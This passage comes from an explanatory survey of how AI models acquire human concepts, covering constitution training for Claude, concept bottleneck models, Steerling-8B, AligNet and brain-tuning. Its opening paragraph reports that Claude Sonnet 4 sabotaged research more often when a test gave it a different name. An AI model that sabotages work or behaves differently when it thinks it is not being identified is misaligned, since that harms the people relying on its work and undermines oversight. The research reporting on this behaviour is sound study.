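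The model did more than memorise the text, since versions that recalled the constitution better also behaved better. But it did not fully apply the principles to its own conduct. When the researchers asked what Claude believes, the answers fitted the constitution better than when they asked the model what it believed itself. They found this gap even in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had trained with these methods. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4 had sabotaged research more often when the test called the AI by a name other than Claude. A name can become a shortcut if good behaviour in training always appears with it.

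As in GRAIL, it is hard to say whose concepts the model learns. The constitution describes Anthropic's intentions, and several Claude models contributed to it along with people inside and outside the company. Claude also wrote and revised the advice used in training. The resulting concept of honesty, for example, comes from human writing but is shaped by one company's choices and the habits of earlier models. Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the training led to the behaviour Anthropic wanted, not whether the model's concept matches how people in general would apply the word.

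OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* is less encouraging. It reports early negative results from training a model on documents about well-behaved or misbehaving AIs, between its initial training on text and its training as an assistant. Documents about misbehaviour made the model behave worse in situations close to those described, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. The kind of document made little difference in more realistic conversations and tasks.

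Kutasov and colleagues found instead that the benefit of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning. But their training exercises were aimed at harmlessness, which would tend to reinforce what the documents had taught, whereas OpenAI's reasoning training may not have. The two companies also used different models and documents, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they do make it doubtful that describing good behaviour is enough by itself.

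In December, Anthropic researcher Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the successes seven months earlier. Kutasov and colleagues had tried many versions of their training data and reported that small differences in quality had large effects. In one case, a single round of revision made the difference between a rate of 19 percent and a rate of 1 percent. A developer can't predict which of these results an explanation will produce from its text alone.

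## What happens when a model is built to reason through concepts that people have named?

Training on explanations doesn't determine whether a network represents an idea, or where and how it does so. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh and colleagues instead reserved one unit in a layer for each concept on a list, such as a bird's wing colour. The network has to compute its answer from the values of those units. If the units mean what their names suggest, a person can see which values an answer was based on and correct any that are wrong.

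### From picture to concepts to answer

A concept bottleneck model consists of two functions. The first, $g$, converts an input $x$, such as a photograph, into a list of concept scores. The second, $f$, converts the scores into an answer. Every training example needs labels for the concepts, $c$, as well as for the answer, $y$, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}\big(f(g(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}}\big(g(x),\, c\big),$$

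where the first term penalises wrong answers, the second penalises wrong concept scores, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count.

Koh and colleagues tried this on 36,369 knee x-rays, which the model graded for arthritis, and on 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species. For the birds, $g$ was a version of the Inception image network and $f$ was a single linear layer. The models were about as accurate as ordinary networks. They also predicted the concepts with fewer errors than probes trained to extract the same concepts from ordinary networks.

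Suppose a model of this kind has to decide whether a photograph of a gull sitting on the water shows a gull or a hawk.

| Concept | Score | Weight for gull | Weight for hawk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webbed feet | 0.2 | 4 | −3 |
| Hooked bill | 0.6 | −1 | 3 |
| White breast | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 |

The linear layer multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. The gull gets $0.8 - 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.1$ and the hawk gets $-0.6 + 1.8 + 0.45 = 1.65$, so the model gives "hawk" a probability of 63 percent. If a birdwatcher sees a webbed foot under the surface and changes the first score to 1, the totals become 4.3 for the gull and −0.75 for the hawk, and the probability of "gull" rises to 99 percent.

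Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, distinguish such a correction from an experiment that sets a score to a fixed value, whatever the picture shows, to estimate the concept's average effect on the answer. Here the effect is easy to see, because raising "webbed feet" from 0 to 1 always moves the balance between gull and hawk by 7 points.

The labels can undermine this. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) explains that the bird data has 112 concepts, and that all training photographs of a species have the same concept labels. A gull whose feet are out of sight is still labelled as having a gull's feet. A network can therefore get the label right by recognising the gull from its head and inferring the feet, and then the score for feet isn't separate evidence that the bird is a gull. The ten concepts for the knee x-rays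 don't have this problem, because their labels can differ between patients with the same grade.

### Information hidden in the decimals

A concept score can also carry information beyond the concept it is named for. Researchers call this concept leakage. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "sports" score that also encodes gender, and credits the idea of leakage to a 2021 paper by Mahinpei and colleagues.

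To see how this can happen, take a model whose only concept is "has wings" and whose task is again to tell gulls from hawks. Both have wings, so accurate scores would be 1 for every picture, and the model could only guess. But $g$ could give gulls a score of 0.98 and hawks 0.99, and the last layer could compute

$$1000 \times (\text{score} - 0.985),$$

which is −5 for gulls and +5 for hawks. The model would then give the right answer a probability of 99.3 percent.

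Training favours this code. With the usual logarithmic penalties, guessing gives a penalty of 0.693 on the task and zero on the concept, while the code gives 0.007 on the task and 0.015 on the concept. Guessing would have the lower total penalty only if $\lambda$ were above 45, and even then the network could use 0.998 and 0.999 with a weight ten times larger, which gives the same answers at a tenth of the concept penalty. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* sets $\lambda$ to 0.01 for the birds and 1 for the x-rays.

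Anyone who checked the concept scores would find them perfect, since 0.98 and 0.99 both round to "yes". But if someone sees that the gull has wings and corrects 0.98 to 1, the last layer computes +15 and the model calls the gull a hawk.

One remedy, which Koh and colleagues already used, is to train $f$ on the true concept labels instead of the scores that $g$ produces. In the example, $f$ would receive a 1 for every bird and could not learn the code. But when the model is in use, $f$ has to work with uncertain and sometimes mistaken scores, which it never saw in training. The model also loses whatever accuracy it gained from the leak, so in the example it can again only guess.

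A model is under pressure to leak when its list of concepts is incomplete. Barbiero and colleagues express the problem as $I(Y;C) < I(Y;X)$, which means that the concepts contain less information about the answer than the input does. A designer can add other units to carry the missing information. Madsen and colleagues describe a 2024 design by Ismail and colleagues that adds a set of unnamed units to the named ones and penalises overlap between the two sets. Part of each prediction then depends on units that have no human description.

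The weights of the last layer can also depend on the input. Each answer is still a weighted sum of named concepts, but nobody can know the weights for the next picture in advance. Barbiero and colleagues point to a compromise in which the model selects from a fixed set of weights. A person can inspect the whole set beforehand but can't predict which weights the model will select.

### When a variable deserves its name

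Barbiero and colleagues define interpretability by comparing two ways of reaching an answer. We can run the model and translate its output into our words, or translate its concepts into our words and work out the answer ourselves. The model is interpretable to us if both ways give the same answer for every input.

Checking every possible input directly is infeasible. Even a picture of 100 black or white pixels has $2^{100}$ possible versions, about $10^{30}$, while ten yes-or-no concepts have only 1,024 combinations. Barbiero and colleagues prove that checking the combinations of concepts can replace checking the inputs only if the concepts keep the information that matters for the answer and each has a sound translation.

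A translation is sound if the variable and the human word apply to the same objects. "Red" translates into the Latin *rubrum*, but not into *unum* ("one"), even if one of the red things is a numeral 1. Whether a translation is sound depends on which objects we consider. The snow detector from the first section could soundly be translated as "wolf" if we consider only its 20 training photographs.

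Comparing the two routes is a stricter test than checking agreement on cases, because it also detects leakage. The leaky "has wings" unit applies to the right animals, but a person told only that two birds have wings could not work out that one is a gull and the other a hawk.

A model can also give the right answers when its units have the wrong names. Suppose a model has to say whether a handwritten 0 or 1 is even, using two units called "zero" and "one", and training rewards only the final answer. The unit called "one" could come on for every 0, and the unit called "zero" for every 1, while the last layer learns that "one" means even. Every answer would be correct despite the swapped names, which Barbiero and colleagues call a reasoning shortcut. But if someone saw that "one" was on for a 0 and turned on "zero" instead, the answer would become wrong. More examples of the same task don't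 fix this. Someone has to supply labels for the units during training, or compare the units with examples afterwards and rename them.

### A library of 33,732 concepts

Ten concepts may be enough to grade a knee, but a language model deals with nearly everything people write about. For Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs used an automated pipeline called Atlas to compile a list of concepts and label the training text with them.

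The researchers began with 6.6 million documents of web text, academic writing, mathematics and code, and split them into 44 million chunks of a few sentences each. Mistral-Small-3.1, an open language model, gave each chunk 10 to 15 short tags, such as "anime" or "fishing-techniques". A clustering algorithm sorted the resulting 14 million or so different tags into 80,000 groups, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" would be grouped together. Mistral rated how coherent the groups were, and the researchers dropped about 17,000. Mistral then named the rest, and another program merged near-duplicates.

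The final library has 33,732 concepts. Of these, 126 come from separate lists that the researchers drew up to cover tone, references to demographic groups and AI alignment. Science accounts for 38 percent of the library because the documents contained so much of it. The researchers then trained a smaller network on 2.3 million labelled chunks and used it to label all of the roughly 11 billion chunks in the training corpus.

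Mistral also graded how well the labels fitted the text, from 1 (absent) to 5 (central). The original tags averaged 3.62, the concepts derived from them 3.50, and the concepts that the smaller network assigned to new text 2.94. People who rated small samples of the tags and concepts gave scores about 0.4 points higher. Madsen and colleagues count a 2, meaning a weak or tangential connection, as a success because they wanted to miss as few concepts as possible. On average, therefore, the labels Steerling learned from are only moderately related to the passages they describe.

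### Do people recognise the concepts?

A language model can find a fluent name for almost any group of tags, so Madsen and colleagues tested the names on people. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words that were much more frequent in chunks with that concept than elsewhere:

$$\text{lift}(w, c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}.$$

Nine participants received the lists without the machine's names for them. They named each list themselves and rated whether its words formed a recognisable concept. They found one in 55 percent of cases, were undecided in 27 percent and found the list incoherent in 17 percent.

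Eight participants then rated how well various names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from.

| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Machine | 3.98 |
| Another participant | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in a library catalogue | 2.08 |

Mistral's names clearly fit, but this doesn't show that it is better than people at naming, because it had 50 to 100 tags to work from while the participants had only the word lists. The study also covers only about a thousandth of the library, and Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't validate every concept individually. Finally, the study concerns words in documents, and a name can describe those words well even if the unit of the same name in Steerling does something else.

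### How a prediction divides

Steerling is a diffusion language model. In training it fills in words that the researchers have masked at random, and it writes in blocks of 64 tokens instead of strictly one token after another. Before it chooses a token, it has a vector $h$ that represents the context, as other language models do. A concept module splits this vector into three parts:

$$h = \underbrace{\sum_i k_i K_i}_{\text{known concepts}} + \underbrace{\sum_j u_j U_j}_{\text{unknown concepts}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon}_{\text{residual}}.$$

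Each known concept $i$ has a name, a learned vector $K_i$, and a score $k_i$ between 0 and 1 for how strongly it is present. Unknown concepts also have vectors and scores, but no names. The residual is whatever remains. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts are active at a time.

The model scores each possible output token $y$ by multiplying $h$ by that token's output vector $W_y$, so the score divides in the same way:

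$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i \cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j \cdot W_y) + \varepsilon \cdot W_y.$$

We can therefore calculate exactly how many points a concept such as "wolves" added to the score of "howl". But the split would be just as exact with random vectors in place of the $K_i$, because $\varepsilon$ is defined as the remainder. The split is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is small and each vector represents the concept it is named after.

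Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes a design in which "every prediction must go through concepts", but Steerling-8B also has a residual that bypasses them. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual because a smaller test model without one did much worse. For instance, it scored about 31 percent instead of 36 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings for a text.

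To measure how much of a prediction the concepts account for, Madsen and colleagues divide the sizes of the known and unknown contributions by the sizes of all three. The result was 87.6 percent for the base model and 89.3 percent after instruction tuning. These figures combine concepts with and without names, though they are often taken as the share that people can understand. Madsen and colleagues don't report the share for named concepts alone, so that share could be most of the total or very little.

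The measure also counts the size of each contribution but not its sign. If "howl" gets 4 points from known concepts, −4 from unknown ones and 1 from the residual, the concepts' share is 8/9, or 89 percent, even though they cancel out and the whole net score comes from the residual. A better test is to remove the residual from the finished model. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* reports that this had only a small effect on several benchmarks, so the concept module seems to provide most of what those tests require. Removing the unknown concepts in the same way would show how well the model can perform with the named ones.

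A forum post, *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model's concepts to match labels could make the model look interpretable without those concepts affecting its decisions. A named concept does have some effect, because its contribution is part of the sum that determines the output, but nothing published on the model rules out that the effect is small.

### How the units get their meaning

Training combines four penalties with equal weight:

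$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{indep}}.$$

The first is for wrong words. The second is for wrong concept scores, but the labels apply to whole chunks, so the algorithm first computes the probability that the concept occurs at least once among the chunk's masked tokens:

$$k^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t).$$

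Scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 on three tokens give 0.93. The third penalty trains the unknown concepts to reproduce what the correct known concepts don't account for. The fourth discourages correlation between the known and unknown parts.

Madsen and colleagues adapted Koh and colleagues' remedy for leakage. Early in training, the output layer received the labels instead of the model's own concept scores, and later it received them half the time. In small test models, phasing out the labels entirely did not reduce general ability, but the concepts' vectors matched their names much less well. Because there are no labels when people use the model, Madsen and colleagues gradually reduced the use of labels from half the time to never over the last 150 billion tokens of base training. This did not worsen the match, perhaps because the vectors had settled by then.

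None of the published measures directly tests for leakage into the named scores. The unknown concepts should reduce leakage, since the model can encode hidden information there instead. The fourth penalty does not prevent it, because it only compares the known part with the unknown part. It would not penalize a "sports" score that also encoded gender, as long as the unknown concepts did not encode gender too.

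It is also hard to tell how accurately the units detect their concepts. The average concept penalty was 0.002, but a model that ignored the text could do about as well. The smaller network assigned only about eight of the 33,732 concepts to a chunk, so giving every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would produce a penalty of about 0.0022. Guide Labs gives a more useful figure, an AUC of 96.2 percent. A text with a given concept gets a higher score for it than a text without it 96.2 percent of the time, so the units do respond to the text. However, for a concept that occurs in one chunk out of 4,000, an average of about 150 chunks without it would still score higher than the one that has it.

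### Do the vectors fit their names?

The most direct evidence on whether the concepts match their names comes from the tokens that each concept promotes. Madsen and colleagues multiplied each concept's vector by the output vectors of all tokens, took the tokens with the highest results, and had Mistral rate from 1 to 5 how well these represented the named concept. For "academic publishers", tokens such as "Wiley" and "ISBN" would support a high rating. The average rating after the main training run was 3.73, where 3 means that many of the tokens are off topic and 4 means that there is only minor noise.

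That run did not directly train the link between a concept and its words. The link emerged from two penalties together, one concerning which concepts a passage contains and the other concerning which words come next. The rating of 3.73 is more impressive because the researchers had not optimised for it. In the next stage they trained the link directly, by rewarding the model for producing a concept's characteristic words when they added its vector. The rating rose only slightly, to 3.77, and was 3.81 after instruction tuning.

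The weak point is that Mistral judged the match after also writing the tags and naming the concepts, so an odd interpretation of a name could affect all three steps unnoticed. Madsen and colleagues defend the judge by citing the human study, but its participants rated words from documents, not the words that Steerling's vectors promote. The method also suits some of their concepts better than others, because "academic publishers" has a characteristic vocabulary, while sarcasm and step-by-step reasoning hardly have one.

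The researchers also tested whether the vectors do what their names suggest when used to control the model. For each of 72 concepts, they added the concept's vector to the model's internal states as it wrote, which is known as steering. Mistral then rated the text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality.

| Method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.03 | 1.11 |
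| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Adding the vector | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Adding the vector, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 |

The first three rows are for the model near the end of its main training run. Adding the vector brought out the concept slightly more than a prompt did, so the vectors have roughly the intended meaning. But adding the vector also made the writing worse, and for about a third of the concepts, the unit stayed close to zero however strongly the researchers applied the vector. Having a unit with the right name was evidently not enough to make the model respond to it. The further training included practice at responding to added vectors, though in a controlled comparison this practice mainly improved text quality (from 0.99 to 1.14) and hardly changed the concept's presence (from 1.21 to 1.24).

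Suppressing a concept caused a different problem, because it made some unrelated words more likely. When the researchers subtracted the vector for academic and commercial publishing, words about publishing became less likely, but words such as "breakpoints" became more likely. The vector's name describes only one end of its direction, and these words lay at the opposite end. The researchers solved this by lowering only the scores of the words that the concept promotes.

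### What the bottleneck costs

The base version of Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 percent on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, including Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, averaged 57.8 percent, but their developers used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The claim that Steerling comes within about 10 percent of its peers is based on these results. The gap is wider after instruction tuning. On a different set of six benchmarks, Steerling averaged 33.6 percent and five such models averaged 45.4 percent, which puts Steerling about 26 percent behind. All of these models are small and far from the current frontier.

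The comparison can't show how much the bottleneck lowers performance, because Steerling also differs from most of these models in its diffusion design, its data and its amount of training. Madsen and colleagues also masked too many words late in the main run, which lowered some scores until they recovered with further training. There is no otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without the concept module to compare Steerling with.

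They did train such pairs at smaller sizes, for both diffusion models and ordinary next-word models. With more compute, the prediction error fell at least as fast in the models with concepts as in those without. This is partly an artefact of the library's size. The library takes up about 89 percent of the parameters in the smallest model but only 4 percent in Steerling, so it puts small models at a disadvantage that shrinks as they grow. Still, there was no sign that adding concepts hurt prediction more at larger scales. From the small models, the researchers predicted an error of 2.61 for Steerling, which used about 250 times more compute than the largest of them. The actual error was 2.72.

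They also report that models become easier to understand as they grow. In the small models, all four measures improved with compute. For Steerling, two measures were slightly below forecast: the fit between vectors and names was 3.77 instead of 3.87, and the concepts' share of predictions was 87.6 percent instead of 91.5 percent. The overlap between known and unknown concepts was 1.55, smaller than the 2.16 forecast from compute, but it rose to 2.86 after instruction tuning. These results suggest that larger models do not get harder to understand by these measures, which leave out leakage and the named concepts' share.

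### Concepts without names

Besides its 33,732 named concepts, Steerling has 101,196 unnamed ones. The researchers chose this ratio of three to one, and in small test models a ratio of five to one brought no measurable benefit. The ratio is therefore not evidence that people lack words for three quarters of what a language model needs.

"Unknown" only means that a concept is absent from the library. Atlas mostly collected topics, but a model that predicts words also has to handle verb endings, punctuation and where a sentence is likely to end. Linguists have names for many of these. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* presents 50 of the unknown concepts as ones people can understand, which suggests that the library lacks at least some concepts that human vocabulary covers.

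Another training run might produce a different set of 101,196 unnamed concepts. Guide Labs argues against looking for concepts in finished models on the grounds that one can divide a model's internal vectors along infinitely many sets of directions, and nothing marks one set as correct. Labels settle the choice for the named concepts, but training requires only that the unnamed ones reproduce the remainder and stay uncorrelated with the named part, which many different sets could do. To test how much of the remainder people can describe, one could name as many of these concepts as possible, add them to the library, retrain the model, and measure how much of each prediction still depends on unnamed units.

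## How do similarity judgments, brain recordings, demonstrations and bodily experience compare with words?

A named unit can only capture a concept that someone thought to list, and people leave much of what they know about things unwritten. For example, a caption for a photograph of a lizard wouldn't say that lizards are more like dogs than like leaves. But most people shown pictures of a lizard, a dog and a leaf will choose the leaf as the odd one out, and a network can learn from that choice. It can also learn from scans of a person's brain, from video of what a child sees, or from the way someone moves a robot's arm.

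### Multiplying human judgments

Muttenthaler and colleagues developed a training method called AligNet that uses people's odd-one-out choices. The choices came from the THINGS collection and cover only one photograph of each object, which is too narrow for training a large network directly. Networks trained that way overfitted, and in almost every run they became worse at learning ImageNet categories from a single example. The researchers therefore used the human choices to adjust one strong network, the teacher, and trained other networks on the teacher's judgments of many more photographs.

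The teacher was SigLIP-So400m, a network that Google had trained to match images with captions. Each human judgment records only which pair of images in a triplet a person picked as most similar, so the researchers first fitted a statistical model to estimate how likely people are to pick each of the three pairs. They then looked for a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ such that replacing each image vector $x$ with $Wx + b$ gave the same probabilities. A penalty kept $W$ close to a plain rescaling, so that near neighbours stayed close together. The network's weights did not change. On test triplets from THINGS, the teacher's agreement with people rose from 44.2 to 61.7 percent, against a ceiling of 66.7 percent.

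Next they passed the 1.28 million photographs of ImageNet through the teacher and sorted them into clusters. They drew ten million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and computed the teacher's probability $p_{ij}$ for each pair. Finally, they trained student networks to give the same probabilities, by minimising for each triplet

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\text{pairs}} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}} + \lambda \lVert \theta - \theta^* \rVert^2, \qquad q_{ij} = \frac{e^{x_i \cdot x_j / \tau}}{\sum_{\text{pairs}} e^{x_k \cdot x_l / \tau}}.$$

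Here $q_{ij}$ is the student's probability for a pair, $\tau$ is a temperature, $\theta$ are the student's weights and $\theta^*$ are its initial weights. The second term helps the student retain what it had already learned.

Suppose the teacher gives dog–lizard a probability of 0.7, lizard–leaf 0.2 and dog–leaf 0.1, while the student gives the same pairs 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The first term is then about 0.59. The quickest way to reduce it is to change each similarity in proportion to $p_{ij} - q_{ij}$, which is +0.5 for dog–lizard, −0.4 for lizard–leaf and −0.1 for dog–leaf. This moves the lizard towards the dog and away from the leaf. Training only on the choice of the leaf as the odd one out would change the similarities in roughly the same direction, but it would keep changing them until the student was certain, even on triplets where people disagree.

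### What the judgments changed

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the students on Levels, their own dataset of broad, single-category and class-boundary triplets. It contains the choices of 473 people, and five people saw each triplet. Participants were told that a choice could depend on meaning or appearance.

The table shows how often each model agrees with the majority of people on the broad triplets. On these triplets, a single person agrees with the majority of the others about 62 percent of the time. For "Matrix only", the researchers fitted $W$ and $b$ for the network itself without changing its weights. For "Unadjusted teacher", they trained the student as in AligNet, but with a teacher that had not learned from human choices.

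| Network and its original training | Original | Matrix only | Unadjusted teacher | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (class labels) | 36.1% | 41.0% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
| DINOv2 (images alone) | 57.4% | 66.1% | 49.4% | 68.6% |
| SigLIP ViT-B (images and captions) | 46.9% | 68.2% | 51.7% | 68.5% |

A matrix was nearly enough for SigLIP and DINOv2, so both networks must already have encoded the distinctions people use but given them too little weight. The label-trained ViT-B gained little from a matrix, so its vectors either lacked those distinctions or held them in a form that no matrix could bring out. DINOv2 is the most informative case for a comparison with language because it had learned from images without captions, and the people who judged the THINGS triplets had used no words. Together, these two sources still took it past the rate at which a single person agrees with the majority.

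AligNet does not test human similarity judgments against words, because its teacher network learned from captions. For ViT-B, nearly two thirds of the gain came from imitating a caption-trained network, without human judgments. For DINOv2, the same imitation made results worse, but adding human judgments more than made up for the loss.

On triplets within a single category, the original networks scored between 41 and 63 percent, and the AligNet versions scored between 59 and 63 percent. On class boundaries, where most of the original networks already did well, all the AligNet versions scored 93 or 94 percent. The networks' uncertainty also became more like people's. On broad triplets, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and how long people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 before the training to about 0.5 afterwards.

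Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested two of Google's chatbots, which had learned from far more language than SigLIP, on the triplets. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the human answer on 55.0 percent of the broad triplets and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 61.3 percent. Google has since replaced both, and given the 6.3-point gain between them, a current model might do as well as AligNet.

### Benefits beyond similarity

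A better arrangement of concepts should help a network learn new ones. Muttenthaler and colleagues gave networks one labelled example of each category in ten collections of images, and AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of 40 cases. DINOv2's accuracy on pet breeds rose to 2.7 times its previous value. Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that networks tend to misclassify but people do not.

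These gains are weaker evidence for human concepts than they appear. In the one-example tests, students of the unadjusted teacher improved almost as much, so most of the improvement came from copying a very good network. The human judgments added a small but consistent gain.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a network with random initial weights on only the teacher's ten million judgments. It did almost as well as the other students on the THINGS triplets and on tests where the training and test pictures come from different subgroups of a broad class, such as different breeds of dog. But with one example per category, it recognised only about 27 percent of ImageNet photographs, compared with 56 percent for SigLIP ViT-B. The judgments conveyed which things belong together but lacked much of the detail needed to recognise them.

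Similarity judgments also leave every concept without a name. If $R$ is a rotation of the whole space, then

$$(R x_i) \cdot (R x_j) = x_i \cdot x_j,$$

so a network and its rotated copy give the same answer to every triplet. No quantity of odd-one-out choices can determine which direction stands for "animal", or whether any single direction does. Somebody still has to label examples or write a description.

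People's answers also depend on the question. In a follow-up, Muttenthaler and colleagues looked for pairs of photographs in the same ImageNet category whose distance apart differed greatly between an AligNet student and a student of the unadjusted teacher. They asked 49 people to rate how similar 200 such pairs were in content, and all 49 agreed more with the AligNet student. Its similarities correlated with the ratings at 0.64, while the other student's correlated slightly negatively. But the instructions told participants to ignore superficial visual features, which a designer matching fabrics would want to compare.

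### Eight classes instead of a thousand

A network may be able to learn the broad arrangement from far less information than ten million graded judgments. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained networks to sort ImageNet photographs into as few as two classes instead of the usual 1,000. A small network based on the 2012 AlexNet design and trained with eight classes matched human similarity judgments better than any of the pretrained networks they tested, including CLIP and DINOv3. The comparison used representational similarity analysis on the THINGS objects and did not include networks tuned on human judgments, such as the AligNet students.

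Mehta and Bonner derived the eight classes from another network, CLIP. They used CLIP to convert every photograph into a vector, then found the three directions along which the vectors varied most (the first three principal components). They split the photographs at the median of each direction. A photograph that is above the median on the first direction, below it on the second and above it on the third gets the code 101. Each of the $2^3 = 8$ possible codes became a class of between 94,000 and 221,000 photographs. The new network started from random weights and was trained using only the codes, not CLIP's vectors.

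A label with eight possible values carries at most 3 bits, whereas one with 1,000 carries up to about 10. Mehta and Bonner point out that this measures the size of the label, not the knowledge used to draw the boundaries. CLIP had already learned from captions before they split its vectors at the median. When they instead drew the boundaries from raw pixels, which separates pictures by features such as brightness, the resulting networks matched brain activity less well than an untrained network did.

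The knowledge can also come from sources other than captions. Boundaries from AlexNet, which learned from class labels, also worked, and boundaries from DINOv3, which learned from images alone, gave similar results in the comparison with brain data. Mehta and Bonner also made eight classes by hand from three distinctions that are easy to put into words: natural or artificial, small enough to hold or larger, and indoor or outdoor. A language model assigned each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories to a class by name, and the researchers corrected the list. A network trained on these eight classes matched human judgments better than one trained on the 1,000 categories, though not quite as well as one trained on the classes from CLIP.

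A likely reason is that the usual penalty for a wrong label treats all wrong labels alike. A network trained on 1,000 categories must separate an iguana from a chameleon just as it must separate an iguana from a banana, and it gains nothing by keeping the two lizards close together. With eight classes, the lizards usually share a label and the banana has a different one. This explanation also fits the results on Levels, where ViT-L, the largest label-trained network, had the best original score on class boundaries (93.7 percent) and the worst on broad triplets (35.5 percent).

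Training with coarse classes also required few pictures. Networks trained this way on 10,000 photographs, about 1 percent of the training set, matched human judgments better than the 1,000-class network trained on the full set. The result also held for three larger and more modern designs.

### Why CLIP can still be better at fine distinctions

CLIP did best when Takahashi and colleagues removed the names of the THINGS objects and had an algorithm match them up again using only the distances between them. This result is compatible with an eight-class network beating CLIP on the same objects in another test, because the two tests measure different things.

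If the 1,854 objects fell into eight groups of about 232, then about 88 percent of the entries in the table of distances would compare objects from different groups. A correlation over the whole table therefore mostly measures whether the groups are in the right places. A network could score well by keeping animals near animals and tools near tools, even if it arranged the animals randomly within their group.

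The same network would fail the matching test. Even if the algorithm matched all eight groups correctly, it would have to match objects at random within each group, getting one per group right on average. That is 8 out of 1,854, or 0.4 percent, whereas several CLIP networks reached about 20 percent. A real eight-class network surely encodes more than the group, since it has to detect fur, wheels and leaves to assign the class, but nothing in its training rewards it for placing a dog closer to a wolf than to a cow.

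When Mehta and Bonner broke their result down, the eight-class network was closer to people than the 1,000-class network for 82 percent of the individual objects and in all ten of the larger categories they examined. However, they compared each object's distances to objects of every kind, so distances between groups dominate this measure too. They also did not compare the eight-class network with CLIP in this way.

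Caption-trained networks do not lead on fine distinctions within a single category. In the single-category triplets in Levels, a person might see three dogs and have to choose the odd one out. The original SigLIP ViT-B chose the same image as people on 53.4 percent of these triplets, while DINOv1, which had learned from images alone, did so on 62.9 percent. AligNet didn't improve DINOv1's score. Captions help a network tell a banjo from a guitar because people write those words, but they seldom record what makes two pictures of guitars look alike.

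### Training on brain recordings

Odd-one-out choices result from a good deal of thought, and a brain scan might reveal some of it. Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, tried to apply this idea to three speech-processing networks. Such networks can predict activity in the brain's language regions, but earlier work had found that their predictions depend mostly on the sound of the words rather than their meaning.

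The recordings came from eight people who each listened to 6.4 hours of stories in an fMRI scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen about every two seconds. The researchers added a layer to the speech network that predicted the activity of 30,000 to 50,000 small volumes of brain tissue, called voxels, from the preceding 16 seconds of sound. They did this separately for each listener, training the new layer and most of the network to reduce the prediction error.

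To measure the result, they predicted activity during a story that they had left out of the training. For each voxel $v$ they divided the correlation $\rho_v$ between predicted and actual activity by an estimate $NC_v$ of how predictable that voxel is at all, and averaged over a region:

$$B = \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{v \in V} \frac{\rho_v}{NC_v}.$$

In the language regions, $B$ rose by about 30 percent for two of the networks, Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. It did not rise significantly for the third, the encoder of OpenAI's Whisper, or for any network in the regions that process sound.

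Two controls make it unlikely that extra training alone would have had the same effect. When the researchers paired the sound with brain activity from other moments, the match became worse than before the training. When they continued to train Wav2vec 2.0 on the stories' audio alone, its performance on other speech tasks hardly changed. When they removed simple features of the sound from each network's vectors, $B$ fell less after training on brain activity than before it. This was true of all three networks, so their match with the language regions had come to depend less on those features.

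As another control, Moussa and colleagues trained Wav2vec 2.0 to predict a text model's internal vectors for the same stories instead of brain activity. Training on brain activity helped on a wider range of tasks, including recognising words and identifying the intent of a spoken command. But the version trained on Llama 2's vectors was slightly better at identifying phonemes and sorting sentences into three types, and this training required no brain scanner.

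Moussa and colleagues take the gains on those two tasks as evidence of better semantic understanding, since text models improve performance on them too. That inference is shaky, because phonemes are units of sound, and a text model could help just by identifying which words occur. In a more direct test, they compared about 2,000 words with words of similar meaning and words of similar sound. Before the training, the networks represented words that sounded alike, such as "divine" and "divide", as more similar than words related in meaning, such as "divine" and "god". Training on brain activity narrowed this gap in the late layers of the two networks they tested this way. The benefits also shrank for larger networks, which suggests that enough ordinary training supplies some of the same information.

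### Small gains in vision

In vision, the effect of training on brain recordings is much smaller. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, took networks that could already classify ImageNet photographs and trained them to predict recordings from people and macaques as well, while they continued to practise classification:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{img}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{img}} + \lambda_{\text{neural}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{neural}}.$$

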